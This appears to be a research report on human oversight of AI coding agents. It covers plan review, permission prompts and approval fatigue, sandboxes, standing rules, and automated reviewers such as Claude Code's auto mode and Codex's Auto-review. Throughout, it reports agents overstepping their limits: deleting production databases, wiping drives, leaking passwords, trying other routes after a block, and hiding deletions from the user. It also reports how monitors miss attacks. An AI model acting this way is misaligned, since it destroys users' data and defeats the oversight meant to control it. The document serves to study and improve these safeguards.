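These results probably understate how well plan review works today. GPT-3.5-turbo was much weaker than current models, and the rule of one action per step was specific to that software. Developers reading plans for their own code also know more about the task than people recruited online know about a stranger's credit card. The measure of trust was also strict. The plan for the credit card task counted as flawed even though it worked in 78 percent of fully automatic runs, so trusting it was often reasonable.

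### What newer tests have found

Newer systems rely less on the user to spot what is missing. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) built a plan mode for Microsoft Excel that asks clarifying questions before it proposes anything. If the user skips a question, the agent makes an assumption and states it in the plan. The plan has at most seven steps of one sentence each, and the user can run the first few before deciding about the rest.

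In a study using Claude Sonnet 4.5, 24 people each worked both with and without this plan mode. With it, they answered more questions at the start, asked for fewer changes later, and rated the tool more highly, but the finished workbooks were much the same. For open-ended spreadsheets, planning seems to move effort to the beginning and make the work more pleasant without clearly improving the result.

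Feng and colleagues found a similar shift when 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat with the same agent. The researchers spent 34 percent of the session inspecting output with Cocoa and 54 percent with the chat. But they spent more time planning and correcting with Cocoa, so the three activities together took 70 percent of the session, compared with 75 percent with the chat. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with no significant difference in ease of use or usefulness.

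Since 2025, better agents and clarifying questions have made planning less burdensome. But neither of the newer studies measured how many faulty plans people catch, so He and colleagues' discouraging result has not been directly retested with a modern agent.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent takes on 100 tasks. The plan is faulty in 12 of them, and in another 18 the plan is sound but the agent makes a mistake carrying it out. Reviewing a plan takes 3 minutes and catches 70 percent of the faulty ones. Reviewing a result takes 15 minutes and catches 60 percent of the faults that remain, and each fault caught at that point requires 30 minutes of rework.

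- With result review alone, the person spends 1,500 minutes reviewing, catches 18 of the 30 faults and spends 540 minutes on rework. The total is 2,040 minutes, and 12 faults get through.
- With both, plan review takes 300 minutes and removes 8.4 faults. Result review takes another 1,500 minutes and catches about 13 of the remaining 21.6, which adds about 390 minutes of rework. The total is about 2,190 minutes, and about 8.6 faults get through.
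- With plan review alone, the person spends 300 minutes, and 21.6 faults get through.

Adding plan review to result review therefore takes about 150 more minutes and stops 3.4 more faults, or 44 minutes for each. To make up for the time it takes, plan review has to save 300 minutes of rework. It saves 0.7 × 0.6 × 30 = 12.6 minutes per faulty plan, because it catches 70 percent of these faults and result review would have caught 60 percent of those anyway. It would save the full 300 minutes with about 24 faulty plans in 100, or with 12 if each repair takes about an hour.

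Each row below changes one input. The cells show total minutes and the number of faults that get through.

| Change | Result review alone | Both | Plan review alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,040; 12.0 | 2,189; 8.6 | 300; 21.6 |
| Rework takes 60 minutes | 2,580; 12.0 | 2,578; 8.6 | 300; 21.6 |
| 24 plans are faulty | 2,256; 16.8 | 2,254; 10.1 | 300; 25.2 |
| 2 plans are faulty | 1,860; 8.0 | 2,135; 7.4 | 300; 18.6 |
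| Plan review takes 10 minutes | 2,040; 12.0 | 2,889; 8.6 | 1,000; 21.6 |
| Plan review catches 20% | 2,040; 12.0 | 2,297; 11.0 | 300; 27.6 |

The best choice also depends on how much time a missed fault wastes. With the original numbers, plan review alone takes the least total time if a missed fault wastes between about 36 minutes and two and a half hours, as it might in a prototype. Above that range, it is best to do both reviews, and below it, to do neither. Result review alone is never best with these numbers, but it can be with others. For example, if plan review catches only 20 percent of faulty plans, result review alone is best when a missed fault wastes between about two and four and a half hours.

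The 20 percent figure is plausible, given how few people distrusted the faulty currency plan. The illustration also assumes that reviewers never damage a good plan. They repair 8.4 plans in this example, so damaging about one in ten of the 88 sound ones would cancel the benefit.

A person can also review some plans more closely than others. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Kiro, says in Doerrfeld's *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026) that her team scrutinizes decisions that are hard to undo, such as how the product handles memory, more closely than optional add-ons. She is describing her own company's product, but the calculation supports her approach, since plan review becomes worthwhile sooner when rework takes more effort.

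### When a sensible plan makes a bad result look right

Someone who has approved a sensible plan may judge the result less strictly. When participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One person using Magentic-UI noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust it anyway.

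If this effect is large, adding plan review could let more faults through than result review alone. In the illustration, this would happen if approving the plan lowered the hit rate for results from 60 percent to below 44 percent.

In He and colleagues' experiment, editing a plan didn't noticeably impair people's judgement of the result. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted the outcome of each task. Excluding tasks where editing had made the plan worse, 64 to 66 percent of the answers were correct in each of the four groups. But every group had a plan to look at, so the experiment can't show whether people would have judged better without one.

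How an interface presents the plan may also help. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks in which an AI produced both a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second considered how the outcome would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance on the AI the most, without adding to mental load. Combining the exercises was not clearly useful and may even have been harmful. Participants thought the what-if exercise was more helpful, so a designer following their preferences would have chosen the less effective one.

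The experiment involved writing, and people examined the plan when the draft already existed, so the results may not fully apply to approving a coding agent's plan in advance. Still, the exercise takes little effort and is well suited to finding faults that are easy to miss in a plan. A user who is asked what the aquarium plan assumes might realize that ticket prices could depend on where the family lives. They could then state this in the request and check that the agent used the right price in the result.

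## Cutting down requests for approval: batches and standing rules

A plan rarely lists every command the agent will run, so the agent's software often has to stop partway through and ask for permission. Each request takes only seconds to answer, but people who get dozens tend to stop reading them. Several designs reduce the number of requests, but all of them can allow a harmful action along with the harmless ones.

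### How a permission prompt works

The language model in an agent writes tool calls, such as shell commands, and the agent's software carries them out. The software first checks each call against its rules. If they neither allow nor forbid the action, the software pauses the session and shows the user a permission prompt. The user can usually allow the action once, refuse it, or allow it and turn off prompts for similar actions. The software passes the result or the refusal back to the model, which chooses its next step. After a refusal, the model may try another way to do the same thing.

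Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent products they surveyed. A single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of them. Most show little more than the command, which may not be enough to judge the action. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, give the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

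### Why people stop reading the prompts

Some people who work with agents recognise approval fatigue in themselves. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share is probably higher, since others may not have noticed or admitted the change. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another stopped caring once the requests began to look alike.

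In the same survey, though, 77 percent of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64 percent at requests they hadn't expected. This extra scrutiny only helps if the prompt makes clear that the action is unusual.

According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and Perplexity both regard approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer's attention as a limited supply that each request reduces. In this model, asking more often improves oversight up to a point and then makes it worse, and an attacker can exploit the limit by flooding the reviewer with requests. These results still need testing with people.

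### What Anthropic's approval figures show

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex. It published these figures in August 2026 to explain why an automated reviewer would replace most prompts, so it had a reason to stress the weakness of manual approval.

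A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are safe. If 10 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, a careful reviewer who rejects those 10 and another 20 by mistake would approve 97 percent. Someone who rejects 30 at random would also approve 97 percent but would usually catch none of the dangerous ones. In one experiment, most of 1,053 paid testers approved a dangerous command planted among their prompts, which is better evidence of inattention. The comparison with plans is also imperfect, since people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

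Many users have also written rules that reduce the number of prompts they see. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command, and another 43 percent allow any program written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one, or only of users with a rule, which would mean that about half did.

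62 percent of users have at some point bypassed prompts altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25 percent of interactive sessions start with prompts bypassed. The 97 percent figure therefore covers only the requests that people still see.

### When approval fails: 290 reports of misused files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness that hadn't yet caused harm. Agents had wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. Among the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 percent involved permanent loss.

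The user's review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't give enough information for a sensible decision. These counts overlap, and many reports had other causes too, such as a wrong action by the model.

The study shows how approval fails but not how often, because people post about disasters rather than uneventful sessions. The 80 reports are 28 percent of the total, close to the share of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts bypassed. The two figures cover different products and periods, but their similarity is a reason not to treat the 80 reports as proof that automatic approval raises the risk. The 31 uninformative prompts are a separate problem, because asking less often won't help someone who can't tell what the command does.

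### Four ways to ask less often

The table compares four remedies. Products often combine them.

| Remedy | What the person decides | What they give up | What still needs its own request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Which folders and network addresses the agent can reach | A say over each action within those limits | Anything outside the limits |
| Grouping by consequence | Whether a set of similar actions may go ahead | A separate decision on each action | Payments, messages, permanent deletions, and actions the software can't classify |
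| Holding changes for review | Whether to keep the finished changes | The chance to stop a mistake before the agent builds on it | Reading secrets, and any effect the software can't undo |
| Standing rules | Which kinds of action to allow, forbid or ask about | Judgement of the particular case | Kinds of action that are sometimes useful and sometimes harmful |

### Sandboxes

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the agent can reach only certain files and network addresses. The agent works freely inside it, and the user sees an approval prompt only when a command needs something outside. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that sandboxing cut prompts in Claude Code by 84 percent. That figure does not show whether people judge the remaining prompts better.

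A sandbox limits how far damage can spread but doesn't prevent damage inside it. An agent can still delete project files that it has permission to edit, or leak a password stored among them if it has internet access. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a production database, an accident that Wang and colleagues attribute to a sandbox that let a development task change live data.

Zhong and colleagues found reports of tight sandbox limits blocking tests, builds and access to graphics processors. The software then offers to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers push people to turn the sandbox off. In their own tests, Codex hit its sandbox's limits and asked to rerun scripts that secretly deleted files. The prompt showed the command but not the deletions, so the user would have had little information for the most important decision.

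### Grouping requests by consequence

Software can also collect several requests and present them together for approval. The simplest way is to group them by time, for example by showing everything that arrived in the last ten minutes. Software can also group requests by the kind of effect the actions would have, such as changing project files or sending data out of the company.

Suppose several agents are working on an online shop while the developer is at lunch. 20 requests for approval build up, and the agents continue with work that doesn't depend on the answers. The thirteenth request is dangerous because the agent would upload an error log containing customers' email addresses to a public website to get help with a bug.

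Grouping the requests by time gives four batches of five. The upload is in the third batch, along with two requests to read files, one to edit a file and one to run a test. If the developer glances at the batch and clicks "Allow all", the addresses become public. If they refuse the batch, they also hold up four harmless actions. They could read all five requests separately, but then the batch saves little more than a few clicks.

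Grouped by consequence, the same queue looks like this:

| Consequence | Requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reads project files that contain no secrets | 8 | One for the group |
| Edits project files that the developer can restore | 6 | One for the group |
| Runs tests inside the sandbox | 3 | One for the group |
| Deletes a folder that the next build will recreate | 1 | Its own |
| Installs a package from the internet | 1 | Its own |
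| Sends customers' email addresses to a public website | 1 | Its own |

This takes six decisions, two more than grouping by time, but the developer no longer has to find the upload among routine requests. The benefit depends on correct labels. If the upload were hidden in a script that the software labeled a test, the developer would approve it along with the real tests in one click.

There is little evidence on how well people handle batches. Only one system in Wang and colleagues' survey, a research prototype called IsolateGPT, bundles actions into a single decision. We found no experiment comparing batched with separate approvals.

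The closest evidence concerns single prompts that explain an action's consequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send the auditor the file. The recipient is allowed and the filename looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's restriction. The paper's interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, repeats the restriction and states that the file contains raw invoice rows.

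In their experiment, 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four interfaces:

| | Short description | Exact details of the action | Details, restriction and full log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Harmless requests approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
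| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

Compared with the short description, the ledger raised the hit rate from 45 to about 76 percent, but each decision took twice as long and felt more demanding. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log contained the same facts as the ledger, and the difference between the two could be due to chance. The analysis was exploratory, and participants saw a harmful request half the time, which probably made them more alert than they would be at work.

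An interface like this is easier to justify if it also requires fewer decisions. At the median times above, 20 ordinary prompts would take about five and a half minutes, and six grouped decisions with the ledger would take a little over three. The real saving could be smaller, because reading a group may take longer than reading a single request.

The software also has to work out the consequence correctly. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring program flagged 107 of 120 harmful actions, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Actions with insufficient evidence should get their own prompt, because a routine group would hide the uncertainty. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automatic rules and sending irreversible, external, unfamiliar or uncertain ones to a person.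 It also proposes a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds that load, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or add reviewers, instead of expecting people to approve faster.

### Holding reversible changes for one review

If software can undo an agent's action, the agent doesn't need approval beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that keeps an agent's changes separate from the user's real files. The agent sees the changed files and can continue working. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent what changed and saves a snapshot that it can return to. At the end, the user sees which files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and decides whether to apply the changes.

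Reading a password or other secret can't be undone, so YoloFS asks before the agent reads files in protected locations. If a malicious package tries to read the user's login key during a build, the prompt names the key file instead of showing only the build command. The user can refuse access to that file and let the agent continue with the rest of the job.

The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command secretly damaged files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it mistook the damage for a normal part of the job. For example, one script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. YoloFS still held these changes back, so a user could have rejected them. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and its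 success rate was almost the same.

These tests used a script in place of a human user, so they don't show whether a person would have noticed the deleted source code in the final review. Waiting until the end also makes that review longer, and by then the agent may have built several hours of work on an early mistake. Emails, payments and changes to an online database take effect outside the held files, so they still need approval when the agent attempts them.

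Git, the version-control program most developers use, offers part of the same protection. But it doesn't track files outside the project or files the developer has told it to ignore, which often contain passwords. An agent can also delete Git's history.

### Standing rules

A standing rule allows a kind of action, forbids it or sends it to the user each time. Only rules that allow or forbid the action save the user effort, and their usefulness depends on how well they describe it. When Codex asks to edit a file with the command `sed -i`, it may offer not to ask about that command again. Accepting would let the agent edit any file that way, not just the one the user intended. Zhong and colleagues attach rules to files and folders instead, so a rule against changing a folder applies whichever command the agent uses.

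A proper standing rule is enforced by software outside the model, which blocks the action even if the model tries it. Writing "never delete my files" in an instruction file doesn't have the same effect, because it works only if the instruction stays in the model's context and the model follows it. In 56 of the 290 reports, the model didn't follow the user's instructions, sometimes because they had dropped out of its context during a long session.

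Many practitioners have firm limits on what agents may do. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 62 percent said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56 percent would never grant full administrator rights. Only 23 percent said the same about deleting files, probably because deletion is often part of the job. A single rule for such actions is harder to write, and 22 percent of respondents preferred to answer each request instead of giving blanket permission.

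### Yan's experiment with standing rules

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. In August 2026, 113 US residents who didn't work in software each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were needed for what the user had asked. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request. They included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

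One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer that allowed eight necessary actions and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the user. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

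| | Approval of every action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval rate when a prompt showed overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). This difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the 14.5-point gap between standing rules and the automated reviewer did not. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through. The rules didn't reliably save time, although the time spent setting them up would matter less over a longer period.

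Yan's explanation comes from exploratory analyses. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so most decisions still came back to them as prompts. Prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 per person, but the rules accounted for only about two of the 7.1 saved. The other five were for actions outside the categories.

The group's 35 participants faced 245 overreach actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 produced prompts, and people approved 133. Participants had therefore explicitly approved about 90 percent of the overreach actions that went ahead. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreach actions without stopping anything necessary, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". This was understandable, because they couldn't know in advance what would come up that day.

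The reason they then approved so much is less clear. People who would have refused an action may have chosen "never" and so not seen the prompt, which would raise the approval rate among those who still saw it. But this can't explain why the group blocked less overall, since that total includes everything the "never" rules stopped. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test this.

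The result suggests that people won't necessarily read more carefully when there are fewer prompts. But 18 actions are too few to show what happens after hundreds, when approval fatigue may matter more. Some participants were also assigned to the standing-rules group after the original random assignment had ended, though the result was similar without them. Overreach also isn't always unwelcome, and a participant who approved the airport lounge pass may have thought it was a good idea, especially as the money wasn't real.

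Yan suggests showing people examples of the prompts an "ask" rule will produce, and helping them write narrower rules. If someone repeatedly approves messages to the same colleague, the software could offer to allow messages to that colleague while still asking about new recipients. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline instead of a real preference. The software should therefore show the user exactly what such a rule would let the agent do without asking, and add the rule only if the user confirms it.

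## Letting an automated reviewer answer routine approval requests

A standing rule treats every matching action alike, so a deletion the user asked for gets the same answer as one the agent decided on itself. An automated reviewer is a model that distinguishes between the two in the user's place. Claude Code's is called auto mode, and Codex's is called Auto-review. Both remove most prompts, but both sometimes allow an action the user would have refused.

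### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code handles each action in this order, with some exceptions:

1. It applies the user's standing rules. A "deny" rule blocks the action, and an "ask" rule still produces a prompt.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder.
3. It sends nearly everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, to a second model called the classifier.

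Claude Code keeps applying narrow "allow" rules, such as one for running the project's tests. It sets aside broad rules, such as one allowing any Python program to run, because they would let risky commands skip the classifier.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it blocks the action, it looks at the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final verdict.

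The classifier reads the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tool calls. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve an action, and hostile text on a web page can't reach it directly. But when the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent found that job in a list or made up the ID. The classifier did worse on a test of overreach when Anthropic let it read everything. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the least overreach but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

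Many of the classifier's decisions depend on how it interprets the user's request. If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches on the shared server, auto mode should block the deletion, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. To approve it, the user has to name the action and what makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers that action once. By default, the classifier also blocks production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and merging a pull request that no person has approved. It allows the agent to install packages that the project already lists and to push ordinary changes to the project's own repository. Anthropic designed it never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. For those, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

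When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. The user gets a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and permission prompts return. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. If nobody answers the prompt, the action doesn't run and the agent continues with the rest of the job.

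### How Codex's Auto-review differs

Codex relies first on its sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a reviewer, itself a Codex agent, that handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as running a command outside the sandbox or contacting a blocked website. It sees more than Anthropic's classifier does and can occasionally look things up, so it might find out where "job abc123" came from. But it also reads text written by strangers or by the agent it reviews, which could mislead it.

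| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What reaches the reviewer | Most actions other than reading and editing project files | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits |
| What the reviewer reads | User's messages, instruction file, most tool calls | User's messages, agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results |
| After a block | The agent tries another way, or the user approves the action | The agent tries a safer way or asks the user, who can approve one retry |
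| When the reviewer gives up | After 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, prompts return | After 3 refusals in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the current turn stops |

Even when a Codex user approves a retry, the reviewer checks the action again and may still refuse it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the savings with 10,000 actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Auto-review therefore reduced the number of prompts a person would have faced from 720 to three, although the sandbox had already handled most of the actions.

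In tests, Auto-review refused 90.3 percent of invented cases in which an agent overstepped and approved 99.1 percent of real requests that users had approved. The second figure measures agreement with users, who may have approved some harmful requests. The reviewer also can't catch harm that stays within the sandbox, and OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* acknowledges that such harm remains possible.

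### When automated review became the default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional preview for customers on Claude's Team plan, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026) reported. Users who had chosen another default kept it unless they agreed to switch. A later version of Claude Code extended the default to interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan.

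OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026, but it was still optional in September. OpenAI's *权限*, a Chinese-language guide to permissions, recommends starting with ordinary approval requests for most tasks. Desktop app users have to enable Auto-review in the settings and then select it.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

To support the change of default, Anthropic published an experiment comparing the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

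The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that 800 were blocked by the classifier alone and six by the tester alone, and the other numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
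| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this sample, adding the testers as a second check would have raised the number of dangerous commands caught from 937 (89.0 percent) to 943 (89.6 percent), with 110 still missed.

Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Because the testers let most dangerous commands through even early on, reducing the number of prompts would not by itself have brought them close to the classifier's rate.

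### How far the result applies

The experiment is good evidence that the classifier beats people who are clicking through a long series of prompts, but weaker evidence that it beats a developer who reads carefully. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used it to justify a decision about that product. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose and knew less about which files mattered. In the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues, people rejected a much larger share of unwanted actions, but they also saw them far more often. Anthropic's test was more realistic in that respect, because dangerous requests are rare in ordinary coding.

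The small benefit of a second check is also specific to these testers. They caught six (5 percent) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15 percent of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. This suggests that the commands the classifier missed were also harder for people to recognise.

However, developers working on their own code have an advantage because they know what they meant by a request. In most of the misses Anthropic examined in an earlier test, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's shared history, and would know that at once if they read the command.

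Suppose such a person could catch 60 percent of the commands the classifier had allowed. They would add about 70 catches instead of six, bringing the total caught to about 96 percent. But they would have to read every allowed command to find them, which is the work auto mode is supposed to remove.

The classifier may also do worse on real mistakes than on clearly dangerous commands. In the earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had overreached during work at Anthropic. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent. Employees had caught and refused some of these actions themselves.

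### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model rated how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

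These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so auto mode could look much safer even if both modes caused serious harm equally often. As a hypothetical example, suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all the harmful ones. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates would be 6.3 percent for manual mode and 2.4 percent for auto mode. A fair comparison requires knowing how often the systems flagged sessions in each mode.

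The users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was not yet the default. Some may have kept manual approval because they were working on production systems, where a mistake does more damage, and others may have chosen auto mode for routine jobs. The comparison is consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but it can't show how much of the difference auto mode caused.

After Anthropic improved the classifier in response to tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on attacks designed to find its weaknesses fell from 12 to 7 percent. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude succeeded in auto mode. Only 0.09 percent succeeded with permission checks bypassed, so most of Claude's resistance came from the agent itself. Auto-review made more difference in this test, lowering the success rate of attacks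 against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03 percent with full access to 5.83 percent.

### The cost of wrongly blocked actions

Anthropic doesn't report a false alarm rate for the 1,053-tester experiment. In Anthropic's earlier test on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions, while the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 percent.

Adding the second stage spares users many unnecessary interruptions but lets more overreach through. The first stage alone missed 6.6 percent of the 52 real cases of overreach, while the two stages together missed 17 percent. Anthropic accepted the higher miss rate in return for fewer false alarms.

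A wrong block usually leads to only one retry, because the agent can look for another way without involving the user. But false alarms may still make up most of the blocks people see. If 10 actions in 10,000 were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would correctly block about eight and wrongly block about 40. A user checking the list of recent blocks would find that five in six of the blocked actions were harmless, and might start approving them out of habit. Repeated false alarms can also mean that the classifier's settings are missing servers or storage that the company trusts, which an administrator can add.

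### What the person no longer sees

A permission prompt lets the developer see what the agent is doing as well as decide whether to allow it. In the trading system, a request to change the test database might have alerted the developer that the agent was using the wrong database. If the classifier allows that command, the developer will see it only by following the session or reading the trace. The list of recent blocks leaves out allowed actions, which include the classifier's most harmful mistakes.

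Auto mode also makes Claude more likely to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. The agent may therefore make more assumptions that the user learns about only at the end, if at all.

The classifier also doesn't check whether the code is correct. Ordinary edits in the project folder never reach it, so it would not flag a fix that fails for partly filled orders. Reviewers have to catch such faults in the final review, which may also take longer. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at companies that adopted it produce about 25 percent more pull requests. People who choose auto mode may already use agents more heavily, but somebody still has to review the extra changes.

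### Actions that a person should still review

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In their post on building auto mode, its engineers write that the mode is a substantial improvement for someone who had been bypassing prompts altogether, but arguably a step backward for someone who had been reading every request carefully.

Users can combine automated review with rules that require a person's approval for certain commands. A team could let the classifier handle package installations and test runs, and set an "ask" rule for the command that deploys the shop's website. Developers would then see a prompt only when the agent was about to change the live site. They might read these rare, important requests more carefully, though Anthropic's experiment didn't test this.

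A standing rule is a safer way to set a limit than a message in the session. The classifier treats "wait until I review before deploying" as a reason to block a deployment, but that message can drop out of a long session. Rules stay in place, but they match the command as written, so a rule for the usual deployment command might not catch a script that does the same thing. The classifier would then be the remaining safeguard, since it blocks production deployments by default.

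## Deciding when an agent should interrupt

An automated reviewer can approve or block an agent's commands, but it can't resolve questions about what the user wants. Suppose the agent fixing the trading system's order bugs finds a case the request doesn't cover. A customer orders 100 shares, gets 60 and cancels the rest, and nothing in the code shows whether they owe the full commission or 60 percent of it. The developer could answer in a sentence but is busy with something else. The agent can interrupt or guess, and either may waste the developer's time.

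### What an agent can do when it is unsure

| Option | In the commission example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and ask | The agent asks and waits | The job stands still until the developer replies |
| Ask and continue with other work | It asks, then fixes cancellations of whole orders | The question still interrupts the developer, and the other work may turn out to depend on the answer |
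| Proceed and record the assumption | It charges 60 percent and notes this in its final report | Later work builds on the guess, and the developer may not read the note |
| Save the question for a digest | It charges 60 percent for now and adds the question to a list that the developer reads at noon | The agent may have to undo a morning's work |

It makes sense for an agent to stop and wait for a person's answer when it can't undo a wrong guess or when the rest of the job depends on that answer. Otherwise, the agent can usually do other useful work while it waits.

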